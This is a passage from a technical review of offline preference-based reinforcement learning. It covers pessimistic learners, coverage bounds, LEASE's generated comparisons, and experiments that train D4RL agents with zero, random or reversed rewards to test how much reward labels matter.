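Suppose a task has one state and ends after one action. The recordings contain action a with a reward of 0.6 and action b with a reward of 0.2. Nobody has tried action c. A reward model predicts 0.9 for c, with an uncertainty of 0.5. A greedy learner compares 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9 and chooses c. A pessimistic learner subtracts the uncertainty, gets 0.4 for c, and chooses a.

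| True reward of c | Greedy learner (chooses c) | Pessimistic learner (chooses a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, as predicted | Gets 0.9, loses nothing | Gets 0.6, loses 0.3 |
| 0.4, one uncertainty lower | Gets 0.4, loses 0.2 | Gets 0.6, loses nothing |
| −0.1, two uncertainties lower | Gets −0.1, loses 0.7 | Gets 0.6, loses nothing |

Pessimism doesn't always lead to the better choice. If c is worth either 0.9 or 0.4, the greedy choice does better on average when the probability of 0.9 is above 40%. The pessimistic learner's choice also depends on how much it subtracts for uncertainty. If it subtracts half the uncertainty, c scores 0.65 and the learner chooses it too.

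The case for pessimism gets stronger when there are many untried actions. Suppose there are ten, each worth 0.4, and the model's prediction for each is independently 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low with equal probability. At least one prediction will be too high 99.9% of the time, so the greedy learner almost always picks an untried action and loses 0.2. With one untried action, this would happen half the time.

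Discarding the reward model still leaves the value of c unknown. Suppose b, a and c are lifts at speeds 1, 2 and 3, and the learner's value function is linear in speed. The recorded rewards are 0.2 at speed 1 and 0.6 at speed 2, so the fitted line gives 1.0 at speed 3. A greedy learner again picks c, but this time it has no estimate of the uncertainty.

CQL and IQL handle the same two labels differently. If CQL stores a separate value for each action, only its penalty affects the value of c, pushing it down for as long as training continues. IQL with τ = 0.7 gives the state a value of 0.48. With β = 3, the recorded actions a and b have weights of 1.43 and 0.43, so a policy that stores a separate probability for each action chooses a 77% of the time, b 23% and c never. Because the labels contain no information about c, the extrapolation to c comes from each learner's design.

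### Why an accurate reward can produce a poor policy

A reward model can be accurate on the comparisons as a whole and still mislead a policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove this for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. They begin with tasks of a single step, such as answering a prompt. From n comparisons, the learner estimates the weights θ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the verdicts most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate θ̂ then satisfies

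‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where θ* are the true weights and C is a constant. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The subscript Σ means that errors count in proportion to how much the compared answers differed. If the answers never differed in some feature, an error in the weight of that feature counts for nothing.

The theorem about policies is less encouraging. Zhu and colleagues show that in some problems, a policy that always picks the answer with the highest estimated reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, so more data of the same kind doesn't bring the loss below that.

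For example, suppose actions a, b and c are worth 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The annotator compares a with b in all but one of the n comparisons, and a with c in the remaining one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she prefers c in that single comparison with probability 0.27. If she does, the best fit places c as far above a as the limits on rewards allow, say 2 points. Since c is actually 1 point below a, the estimate is off by 3. Only one comparison in n involves c, so the weighted error is about 3/√n, or 0.3 for 100 comparisons and 0.03 for 10,000. The greedy policy still picks c and loses 1 point. Because this happens with probability 0.27, the expected loss is about 0.27 however large n becomes.

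Pessimism fixes this if the comparisons cover the good actions well enough. A pessimistic learner considers how low each action's reward could be, given the comparisons, as well as the best estimate. The reward for c could be very low because only one comparison includes it, while the many comparisons of a with b leave little doubt about a, so the learner picks a. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss of such a policy shrinks in proportion to √((d + log(1/δ)) / n), the same rate as the error bound for the weights. Their result for tasks with many steps has the same rate, with the features summed over each clip.

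Annotators sometimes rank K answers at once, as in the training of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. A learner can fit the whole ranking or split it into K(K − 1)/2 separate comparisons. Both methods lead to near-optimal policies when combined with pessimism, though fitting the whole ranking uses large datasets more efficiently.

The pessimism can come from the learning algorithm instead of the reward model. Zhu and colleagues name CQL and IQL among the algorithms that could supply it, which fits the view of Xu and colleagues that a labeled dataset and a pessimistic learner are enough. CQL does supply it in the example with three actions. Suppose that only one of 100 comparisons involves c, and that the annotator prefers c in that comparison. Binary labels then average about 0.23 for a, −0.24 for b and +1 for c, so the worst action has the highest average label. But c accounts for only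 one of the 200 recorded actions. With α = 1 and a separate value for each action, CQL's penalty lowers the value of c to about −3, while a ends up at about 0.14, so CQL picks a.

The same remedy can fail when the laboratory adds its uncompared clips. Suppose these contain another 5,000 records of c, and a reward model that has learned from the one mistaken verdict gives all of them a high reward. Action c is now the most frequently recorded, so CQL's penalty does not lower its value. CQL's pessimism depends on how often an action was recorded, but confidence in a reward depends on how many comparisons bear on it. When every recorded clip belongs to a comparison, frequently recorded actions usually appear in many comparisons too. With 900 uncompared clips they may not, and one would have to penalize uncertain reward predictions directly.

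### What the comparisons must cover

Zhu and colleagues' results assume linear rewards. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to general classes of reward functions, including neural networks and rewards that depend on a clip as a whole. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Fit a reward function to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
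2. Keep every reward function that makes the verdicts almost as probable as the best one does.
3. Choose the policy that does best when the least favorable of these functions is used to judge it.

Step 3 evaluates a policy by its expected reward minus that of a fixed reference, usually clips like those in the dataset. The reference is necessary because comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant. Without it, the least favorable reward function could be the one with the lowest constant, which is unrelated to the policy's quality.

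The guarantee depends on how well the comparisons cover a *target policy*, the policy that the learner is supposed to match. A *coverage coefficient*, also called a concentrability coefficient, measures this. Let D(A, B) be the true difference in total reward between clips A and B, and let D_r(A, B) be the difference according to a reward function r. The coefficient C is the largest value, over all reward functions in the class, of

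E[D(A, B) − D_r(A, B)] / √E[(D(A′, B′) − D_r(A′, B′))²],

or zero if that value is negative. In the numerator, A comes from the target policy and B from the reference, so the numerator is the amount by which r undervalues the target policy. In the denominator, A′ and B′ are a compared pair, so the denominator is the typical error of r on the kind of pairs the annotator judged. If C = 2, a reward function that is typically off by 0.1 on such pairs can undervalue the target policy by at most 0.2. If some reward function is right about all such pairs but undervalues the target policy, C is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

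Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, restate the number of comparisons that the theorem requires. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it is

N ≈ k² · C² · log(M/δ) / ε².

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall from the target policy, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and M measures how many different patterns of preference the reward class can express. For linear rewards, log M grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Halving ε or doubling C quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

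The factor k can be far larger than the others. It equals 1 divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible differences in reward. If a clip's total reward lies between 0 and 1, k is about 5. If it lies between 0 and 20, as with 20 steps worth up to 1 each, k is about 485 million. An annotator almost always prefers a clip that leads by 10 points or by 20, so her choices barely distinguish the two leads. The bound covers the worst case and greatly overstates what most problems need, so it doesn't give the laboratory a usable number.

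Comparing single actions instead of whole clips largely avoids this. The annotator sees one state and two possible actions, and judges which is better if the agent acts optimally afterward. The number of comparisons required then depends on how much a single action can matter, which may be far less than the total reward of a clip. Coverage is also easier, because the data must represent pairs of state-action pairs rather than pairs of whole clips. But the theorem needs an additional assumption that limits how often actions are nearly tied, and the annotator must imagine an optimal continuation that no clip shows her.

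Learning from comparisons of whole clips requires more data coverage than learning from known rewards. Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds that show this, and describe the result as, to their knowledge, the first theoretical separation between standard and preference-based offline learning. Suppose each clip of the robot arm has two steps, a slow or fast lift and a gentle or rough landing. Slow is worth 1 more than fast, and gentle is worth 1 more than rough. The annotator only compares a slow lift with a rough landing against a fast lift with a gentle landing. The two clips are equally good, so her verdicts split evenly.

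Every action occurs in half the clips. Given the reward for each step, the learner could identify slow and gentle as the best combination. It can't do so from the comparisons, because the verdicts would split just as evenly if fast and rough were the better actions. Binary labels don't help either, since they average zero for all four actions. The reward of a state-action pair can therefore remain unknown even when the pair appears in the preference dataset hundreds of times and is labeled each time.

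Researchers disagree somewhat about how practical these algorithms are. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that step 3 is computationally hard in general and suggest turning the limit on reward functions into a penalty term. Xu and colleagues write that no one yet knows how to implement either theoretical paper's methods in practice. Binary labels are easier to apply, but the resulting policy has no comparable guarantee.

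Later papers change the definition of coverage. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes two ways to choose clips for comparison, drawing them uniformly from the recordings and picking those the learner is most uncertain about. Its coverage coefficient is defined for the distribution of compared clips, so it changes with the laboratory's choice of clips. The paper also subtracts a baseline from rewards, for the same reason as Zhan and colleagues.

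*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends an existing coefficient for environment models to include errors in the reward function. The existing coefficient is based on the worst model compatible with the data. The paper defines a Bayesian version that averages over models according to their probability, and proves that it is never larger than the worst-case version. Similarly, in the choice between a and c, if c is equally likely to be worth 0.4 or 1.4, a learner that plans for the worst case uses 0.4 and picks a, while one that averages uses 0.9 and picks c.

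### Comparisons of generated clips

If the comparisons cover too little, one could generate more, as Liu and colleagues do in a method called LEASE. They train an environment model on the recordings and an ensemble of three reward models on 100 comparisons. During policy training, they run the current policy in the environment model to produce pairs of clips that nobody recorded. The reward models predict which clip of each pair is better, then train further on these predictions, called *pseudo-labels*, together with the original 100 comparisons.

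A reward model trained on its own predicted preferences may reinforce its mistakes, so LEASE keeps a generated pair only if the three models' predictions are confident and consistent. Their average predicted probability for the preferred clip must exceed 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task, and the spread among their predictions must be below 0.05 or 0.08. LEASE uses the generated clips only to train the reward model. The policy trains on the original recordings, with rewards from the improved reward model.

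The tests used three simulated walking or running bodies and three tasks for a simulated hand, all from D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline learning. A score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to an expert. People judged the walking and running clips, while the true reward determined the judgments for the hand tasks. Each figure below is an average over six datasets.

| Learner and tasks | 2,000 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 100 comparisons plus generated ones |
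|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, walking and running | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| IQL, walking and running | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| CQL, hand | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| IQL, hand | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

Generated comparisons raised the average in all four rows, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. In the first row, one of the six datasets accounts for more than two thirds of the gain, and its score varied widely across the three training runs (98.6, with a standard deviation of 18.1). With IQL, the method recovered little of what 2,000 comparisons achieve on walking and running. On one dataset that mixes mediocre and expert behavior, it scored 55.9 against 94.3. Liu and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to the narrow range of behavior in expert data, which also limits the variety of the generated clips.

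The figures for 2,000 comparisons come from an earlier benchmark with different network designs. When Liu and colleagues ran that benchmark's method with CQL on only 100 comparisons, it scored 62.8 on the walking and running tasks and 59.2 on the hand tasks. LEASE scored 1.6 and 2.3 points higher, respectively.

The filter appears to matter. Without it, CQL scored 76.0 on one walking dataset and 54.4 on one hopping dataset, slightly below the 77.4 and 55.8 it reached with no generated comparisons at all. Yet the filter's measured effect on the pseudo-labels is small. Their accuracy on three hand datasets averaged 87.4% with the filter and 85.4% without. (The paper's text claims gains of 4.5%, 2.8% and 6.9% on the three datasets, which its own table doesn't support.)

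COMBO also needs rewards on generated steps to train its policy. With LEASE's reward model, it averaged 62.9 on walking and running, compared with 64.4 for CQL and 66.4 for IQL. Liu and colleagues suggest that algorithms with an environment model are more sensitive to reward errors. That would fit the way COMBO uses rewards, but they didn't run COMBO with the true rewards, so its lower average could have another cause. COMBO also clearly beat both CQL and IQL on one of the six datasets.

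### What the theory behind LEASE guarantees

Liu and colleagues also bound the reward model's *generalization error*, its expected loss on new comparisons. With N comparisons in total, real and generated, the loss on new data is at most the sum of four terms:

- the loss on the training data;
- η · Ω, where η is the share of wrong pseudo-labels and Ω is the largest possible loss on a single comparison;
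- a term that grows with the flexibility of the reward model;
- 3 · √(log(2/δ) / (2N)), which allows for chance in the sample.

Generating comparisons reduces the last term but adds the second. For δ = 0.05, going from 100 comparisons to 10,100 lowers the last term from 0.41 to 0.04. If 12.6% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, as on the hand datasets, and the confidence threshold is 0.95, the model gave the correct verdict a probability below 0.05 in each wrong case. Ω is then at least 3.0 and the second term at least 0.38, so the two changes roughly cancel. A stricter filter leaves fewer errors, but each one adds more to the second term. The theorem also assumes that generated clips come from the same distribution as the new data, so it doesn't account for errors in the environment model. Liu and colleagues leave those errors to future work.

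A second theorem bounds how much worse the learned policy can be than the one that produced the recordings. The bound has one term for the offline algorithm's own error and another for the reward model's error, which grows with a coverage coefficient for state-action pairs. This coefficient is the ratio of the average reward error under the learned policy to the average error on the recordings. Most offline algorithms work with single steps, so this form would be easier to combine with their existing guarantees than one based on whole clips.

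However, the proof relies on the claim that the average reward error on the recordings approaches zero as comparisons accumulate. This claim fails if the learned reward is too high by the same constant everywhere, because comparisons can't reveal the constant. One step of the proof also treats 1/4 as the smallest slope of the sigmoid, when it is the largest. In the theorem of Zhan and colleagues, the factor k accounts for small slopes and the reference policy deals with the constant. A corrected version of the LEASE theorem would probably need both the factor and the reference policy.

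Liu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the accuracy of the reward function has little influence on performance in the environments they tested. With CQL, cutting the real comparisons from 100 to 20 lowered LEASE's average on walking and running only from 64.4 to 63.6. They also ran the earlier benchmark's method on three datasets with 100, 500 and 1,000 comparisons. The scores were 56.6, 55.8 and 55.6 on a hopping dataset, 43.3, 43.4 and 43.3 on a running dataset, and 103.3, 103.8 and 103.6 on a door-opening task.

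## Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

Liu and colleagues got almost the same scores from 100 comparisons as from 1,000. Perhaps 100 comparisons were enough to learn the rewards, or perhaps the policy learner hardly needed rewards on those datasets, in which case the scores can't be used to judge the reward model. Training the same algorithm on the same recordings with obviously wrong rewards can distinguish between these explanations. This check has to come before any comparison of labeling methods, because if an algorithm can solve a benchmark with meaningless rewards, its scores there can't be used to determine which labels are better.

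### Zeros and averages in place of rewards

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran this check on 17 D4RL datasets. They kept the recorded states and actions but replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward. They then trained CQL, BCQ, BEAR and advantage-weighted regression (AWR). AWR imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to high returns. BCQ and BEAR learn values but keep the policy close to the recorded actions.

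For AWR, the *degradation* is the score with true rewards minus the best of three other scores (average reward, zero reward and a random policy), divided by the score with true rewards minus the worst of the three. On the medium-sized maze, for example, it is (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5), or 86%.

| Dataset (AWR) | Degradation | True rewards | Zero reward | Average reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
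| Maze2D, small | 87.3% | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| Maze2D, medium | 86.3% | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Merging traffic, random data | 57.7% | 160.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 117.0 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 4.6% | 4,138 | 3,830 | 3,935 | −286 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 2.5% | 4,096 | 3,898 | 3,984 | −286 |
| Hopper, medium | 0% | 1,152 | 964 | 1,193 | 18 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 0% | 468 | 493 | 511 | −286 |

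The half-cheetah is a simulated running body, and the hopper is a simulated body with one leg. "Medium" data come from a mediocre policy, and "medium-replay" data from many policies of varying quality. In Maze2D, the recordings show a ball traveling to randomly chosen places, while the test uses one fixed target. Without useful rewards, a learner can't distinguish the journeys that help reach that target from the rest, so its score falls sharply. In expert data, every recording already shows the task done well, so copying is enough.

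The last row of the table is weak evidence for that explanation. With true rewards, AWR scored 468 on expert data and 4,096 on mediocre data, so it had clearly failed to learn from the experts. A degradation of 0% can mean that meaningless rewards are good enough or that the learner fails with any rewards. BEAR provides better evidence because, on the same expert data, it scored 11,329 with true rewards, 11,269 with the average reward and 10,628 with zeros.

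Sensitivity to rewards also depends on the algorithm. On the half-cheetah's medium-replay data, where AWR lost almost nothing, CQL fell from 5,603 to 1,145 with the average reward and to −512 with zeros. (The published percentages for CQL, BCQ and BEAR use a different denominator, so one can't compare them with those for AWR.)

On a dataset that is insensitive to rewards, a comparison of reward-learning methods may mostly measure noise. Shin and colleagues also trained reward models with five ways of choosing which clips to compare, and reported scores on a scale where true rewards give 100 and a random policy gives 0. On the half-cheetah's expert data, the five methods scored between 86 and 176, averaged over three training runs. Zero rewards would score 103 on that scale, but a reader who saw only the 176 might credit its method with a large improvement.

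### Imitation, and the information in an early ending

When all rewards are set to zero, AWR becomes *behavioral cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, in which the learner copies all recorded actions equally. AWR weights each recorded action by exp((R − V) / β), where R is the return that followed the action, V is the average return from that state and β is a constant. With zero rewards, R and V are both zero, so every weight is exp(0) = 1. IQL also becomes behavioral cloning, because its weights depend on Q − V and both values converge to zero.

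A constant reward other than zero can still contain information if some recordings end early. Suppose two recordings continue from the same state, one for 5 steps and the other for 15, and every step has a reward of 1. The returns are 5 and 15, and V is 10. With β = 5, the weights are 0.37 and 2.72, so AWR imitates the longer recording about seven times as strongly. With a reward of −1, it would favor the shorter one. The hopper's episodes end when it falls, so a positive constant rewards it for staying upright, which is much of the task.

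Binary labels avoid part of this problem. When the clips in each pair are equally long, the labels average exactly zero, so the zero-reward and average-reward controls are the same experiment.

### Rewards that point the wrong way

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and also tried rewards that were actively misleading. They trained about 16,000 agents with the true rewards or with one of three replacements:

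- zero for every step;
- a random number between 0 and 1 for every step;
- the true reward with its sign reversed.

The experiments used IQL, CQL, ATAC, PSPI and Decision Transformer. ATAC and PSPI are explicitly pessimistic and have theoretical guarantees. Decision Transformer predicts the next action from the preceding steps and a desired return. The scores below are averages over ten training runs, on the same D4RL scale as the LEASE results.

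| Dataset and algorithm | True | True, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Reversed | Behavioral cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| Hopper medium, IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 53.3 |
| Hopper medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| Hopper medium-replay, IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 26.7 |
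| Walker medium, CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 | 68.1 |
| Half-cheetah medium-expert, ATAC | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 67.9 |

On the hopper's medium data, ATAC did better with each of the wrong rewards than with the true ones. The true reward is higher when the hopper stays upright and moves forward, so the reversed reward penalizes both. Yet ATAC trained on reversed rewards kept the hopper up for 998 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 808 for true rewards and 457 in the recordings. Imitation can't explain this, because behavioral cloning scored only 53.3.

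The second column of scores helps explain the failures. Whenever Li and colleagues used wrong rewards for the hopper and the walker, they deleted the steps in which the body falls. As a check, they also trained with true rewards after the same deletion. CQL then scored 2.1 on the walker's medium data, about as badly as with zero rewards. The deletion therefore caused CQL's failure there, and it also caused IQL's failure on the hopper's medium-replay data. The researchers suspect that training becomes unstable without a signal that an episode has ended.

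Only ATAC clearly failed because of the wrong rewards. On the hopper's medium-replay data, it scored 99.4 with true rewards after the deletion, but between 48 and 77 with wrong ones. On the half-cheetah's medium-expert data, where nothing had to be deleted because episodes never end early, wrong rewards about halved ATAC's score. Decision Transformer's scores hardly changed with the rewards, perhaps because it doesn't explicitly maximize returns. Its four scores on the hopper's medium data lay between 62.4 and 63.5.

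The team repeated the experiment on 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. Each dataset had 10 recordings of a working program and 100 of the same program with noise added to its actions. In a peg insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of attempts with true rewards, 88% with zero rewards, 83% with random rewards and 92% with reversed rewards. IQL's success rate fell from 60% with true rewards to 11% with reversed rewards. In drawer opening, ATAC succeeded in 72% of attempts with true rewards and 35% with zero rewards, while simple imitation succeeded in 88%.

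### How pessimism can take the place of rewards

Li and colleagues explain these results by two things together, a property of the algorithms and a property of the data:

1. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low values to state-action pairs that are missing from the data.
2. Because values include what follows, a recorded action also gets a low value if it leads to a place where the recordings stop.
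3. If the penalty is large enough, it outweighs anything the learner could gain from the wrong reward. The learner then prefers policies that stay within the data for a long time, a tendency that the researchers call a *survival instinct*.
4. In some datasets, the only way to stay within the data for long is to do the task well, so the learner does it well.

In their illustration, an agent in a grid should reach a key (true reward +1) and avoid lava (−1). A recording ends as soon as the agent touches lava, but can continue forever if the agent reaches the key, because it may stay there. The algorithm, a simple form of value iteration, uses a 1/√n penalty like the one in the earlier example of slow and fast turns, and assumes the worst outcome after a short recording ends. It found the same policy with zero, random or reversed rewards, and that policy reaches the key. Behavioral cloning, which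 copies all the recorded moves, including those toward the lava, did not find this policy.

The pessimism has to be strong enough to outweigh the wrong rewards. Suppose the agent stands between the lava and the key, and the rewards are reversed, so that the lava gives +1 and the key −1. If the algorithm assigns a value of −10 to the unknown future after the lava, the total for the lava is 1 − 10 = −9, and the agent goes to the key. If it assigns only −1, the total for the lava is 0, which is higher than the key's −1, and the agent walks into the lava.

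In the hopper's medium data, a recording's length is almost proportional to its score, because a hopper that runs badly soon falls. The researchers call this *length bias*. The medium-replay data contain more varied behavior, so a policy can stay close to them in more ways, including mediocre ones. The half-cheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, and their scores in the medium-expert data range from 0 to nearly 100, so a learner can distinguish good recordings from bad ones only by their rewards.

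The Meta-World data has length bias only because the researchers ended each episode when the robot succeeded. The algorithm then treats success as a state it can stay in forever, whereas a recording of a failure stops after 500 steps. In the original benchmark, successes and failures are equally long, and the researchers say that such data generally lacks the bias.

### The theorem

The theorem makes the argument precise. Let μ be the distribution of recorded state-action pairs, r the true reward and r̃ the reward that the learner receives. Let c(s, a) be 1 for pairs that never occur in the data and 0 for all others. Write V_r(π) for the expected return of policy π under reward r. A sufficiently pessimistic learner then approximately solves the problem

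maximize V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0.

Because c is never negative, the constraint means that the policy must not leave the data. The learner may receive any reward r̃ from some class of rewards. The data are *1/ε-positively biased* for this class if every policy that solves the problem to within δ, for any r̃ in the class, satisfies

V_r(π*) − V_r(π) ≤ ε + O(δ),

where π* is the best policy under the true reward. Suppose all policies that stay within the data have true returns between 90 and 100, and the best possible return is 100. Then ε is 10, and a wrong reward can cost the learner at most about 10 points. If their returns range from 0 to 100, ε may be 100 and the bound is worthless.

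Theorem 1 assumes that the data cover π*, that they are positively biased and that the algorithm is pessimistic enough. With high probability, the learned policy π̂ then satisfies

V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι),

where ι approaches zero as pessimism and the amount of data increase. (This is the formal version. The informal statement in the main text leaves out ε.) The theorem also limits the chance that the policy ever leaves the data.

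The proof relies on the dataset fixing rewards only for recorded pairs. A pessimistic algorithm has to do reasonably well under every reward function that agrees with the dataset on those pairs, including one with a huge penalty for all other pairs. A policy that strayed from the data would do terribly under that function. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI, MOPO and several other algorithms have this property. Their list doesn't include IQL or CQL, which may be why those two were less robust in the experiments.

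Data from a perfect expert are positively biased for any reward, because a policy can stay within the data only by acting like the expert. But if the expert occasionally takes a terrible action at random, the data include that action too, and the bias may disappear, although plain imitation would still work well.

The researchers estimate the bias of a real dataset by dividing the best possible score by the difference between that score and the lowest score under the three wrong rewards. ATAC's lowest score on the hopper's medium data is 91.5, so with 100 as the best score, the estimate is 100 / (100 − 91.5), or about 12. ATAC's estimate for the half-cheetah's medium-expert data is 1.7.

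The bias can also produce behavior the engineers don't want. If the laboratory had recorded only fast, careless carrying, an arm that stays within that data would be careless even if every reward label were correct.

Two further points limit what the experiments show. Deleting the falls puts falling outside the learner's data, and a person had to know that falls are bad to delete them. The team also chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, by measuring true scores in the simulator. A laboratory that can't run its robot has no such scores and might pick a setting at which the wrong rewards seriously harm performance. The choice can be fragile. With random rewards on the hopper's medium-expert data, PSPI scored 101.1 in the tuning runs and 58.8 in the final ones.

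A separate test of the safety claim gave mixed results. The team deleted all unsafe steps from 16 datasets of a safety benchmark and trained ATAC on what was left. It stayed within the benchmark's cost limit on nine of the 16.

### Controls for a study of reward labels

According to the theorem, an offline learner can do well because its rewards are right or because its data are favorable, and its score alone doesn't show which. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training every algorithm with wrong rewards as well as true ones. Their advice applies directly to binary labels, which Xu and colleagues tested on D4RL.

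Results on the half-cheetah's medium-expert data show why such a study needs both a zero-reward and a random-reward control. IQL scored 94.8 there with true rewards, 56.5 with zeros and 70.8 with random rewards. If a set of labels led to a score of 75, that would be 48% of the way from the zero-reward score to the true-reward score, but only 18% of the way from the random-reward score to the true-reward score. The control runs also need the same tuning and the same treatment of early endings as the runs with labels, or a difference like CQL's on the walker could be mistaken for an effect of the rewards.

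For binary labels, one could add a control in which a coin toss decides which clip in each pair gets +1. This would remove the annotator's judgment but keep the size of the labels and their arrangement in clips. If the score stayed the same, the judgments would have contributed nothing to it.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* cites both sets of wrong-reward results as a reason to avoid D4RL. It introduces new datasets from Meta-World and a second collection of simulated control tasks, and reports that existing methods could not properly learn many of the tasks even from a large number of comparisons. *D5RL* (2024) instead proposes replacing D4RL because scores on it are increasingly close to the maximum. New and harder tasks don't necessarily solve the problem of wrong rewards, since a hard task can also have favorable data.

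The offline experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) follow Shin and colleagues in including two IQL reference scores for each task, one with true rewards and one with all rewards set to zero. On most tasks, the scores with learned rewards fell between these two. The experiments have no random-reward control, so the zero-reward score may be too low as a lower limit on tasks like half-cheetah.

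Even a small study can be convincing if it includes a reference score. Shin and colleagues asked six people to compare clips from the medium-sized maze. A reward model trained on 15 comparisons from their pooled answers led to a score of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for true rewards and 34.5 when all rewards were set to zero. The comparisons recovered 88% of the difference between the zero-reward and true-reward scores.

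The same team also designed tasks that no learner can solve without using the rewards. They recorded 1,000 random attempts at moving a cart with a pole attached to it. Every attempt lasted 200 steps, so its length contained no information. From this single dataset they trained one policy to balance the pole, one to spin it clockwise and one to spin it counterclockwise, each with its own set of preferences.

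| Behavior | Steps out of 200 in the recordings | Steps out of 200 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning counterclockwise | 72 | 190 |

If the rewards had no effect on training, the learner would produce the same policy all three times, and no policy can spin the pole in both directions at once.

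## Experiments that label the same preference data in different ways

Xu and colleagues trained policies on the same recorded clips with different rewards. They used nine D4RL datasets, covering three simulated bodies (half-cheetah, hopper and walker) and three kinds of recordings (medium, medium-replay and medium-expert). From each dataset they drew random pairs of 20-step clips, which a program labeled in place of a human annotator. The program scaled the true rewards to lie between −1 and 1, calculated the Bradley-Terry probability of each clip winning, and picked the winner at random with that probability. The labels are therefore unreliable when two clips have similar total rewards. A clip whose reward is higher by 0.02 per step leads by 0.4 in total and wins 60% of the time, while a clip that leads by 0.1 per step wins 88% of the time.

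The comparison has four arms:

- The first trains a standard offline algorithm on the clips with their true rewards.
- The second gives the algorithm binary labels instead.
- The third fits a reward model to the verdicts and uses it to label the same clips. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes labeling recorded steps with a fitted model as the common procedure.
- The fourth is inverse preference learning (IPL), which has no separate reward function. It also received the whole D4RL dataset without rewards, so it had more recordings than the other three.

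| Arm | Total score, nine datasets | Average |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 764.67 | 85.0 |
| Binary labels | 586.86 | 65.2 |
| Reward model used as labeler | 506.04 | 56.2 |
| IPL with extra recordings | 350.79 | 39.0 |

Binary labels beat the reward model on seven of the nine datasets and lost on the medium data for the hopper and the walker. If each method were equally likely to win on each dataset, there would still be a 9% chance that binary labels won on at least seven. The loss on the hopper's medium data is also weak evidence against binary labels, since Li and colleagues found that meaningless rewards worked about as well as true ones on that dataset.

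None of the four arms uses deliberately wrong rewards, so the totals have an upper reference but no lower one. Li and colleagues' scores can't serve as the lower reference because they come from training on whole recordings. Cutting recordings into 20-step clips removes much of the information in their length, which may weaken the survival instinct. Only a control run with wrong rewards on the same clips could show how much of the 586.86 comes from the verdicts.

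### Fewer clips, more verdicts and repeated steps

The paper's first version gives spreads for two datasets, with all the clips and with smaller shares of them.

| Dataset and share of clips | True rewards | Binary labels | Reward model | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah medium-expert, 100% | 85.0 ± 6.5 | 91.9 ± 2.0 | 43.1 ± 0.3 | 35.4 ± 2.7 |
| 50% | 87.5 ± 2.8 | 89.7 ± 2.8 | 43.4 ± 0.7 | 32.9 ± 6.1 |
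| 20% | 89.3 ± 3.8 | 76.9 ± 6.0 | 43.9 ± 0.8 | 34.4 ± 3.9 |
| 10% | 83.7 ± 7.1 | 64.8 ± 5.7 | 48.8 ± 2.8 | 32.4 ± 4.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay, 100% | 76.7 ± 8.0 | 32.0 ± 13.7 | 3.5 ± 3.4 | 8.6 ± 1.8 |
| 50% | 55.8 ± 37.4 | 29.2 ± 6.5 | 4.0 ± 3.8 | 13.8 ± 7.8 |
| 20% | 13.9 ± 7.0 | 5.6 ± 4.2 | 7.9 ± 3.4 | 10.2 ± 5.0 |
| 10% | 4.8 ± 1.8 | 7.4 ± 5.9 | 4.4 ± 4.8 | 8.3 ± 4.9 |

Each score is an average over the policies saved at the last ten training checkpoints. The first version doesn't state the number of training runs, so the spreads may partly reflect fluctuation within a run. It also doesn't name the learner for this table, but the half-cheetah score of 91.9 matches the one it reports for CQL elsewhere.

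On the half-cheetah, true rewards worked as well with a tenth of the clips as with all of them. The recordings were therefore sufficient, and the score with binary labels fell from 91.9 to 64.8 because there were fewer judgments to average out the noise. On the hopper, no method scored above 14 with 20% of the clips or fewer, even with true rewards, so those two rows don't show which labels are better.

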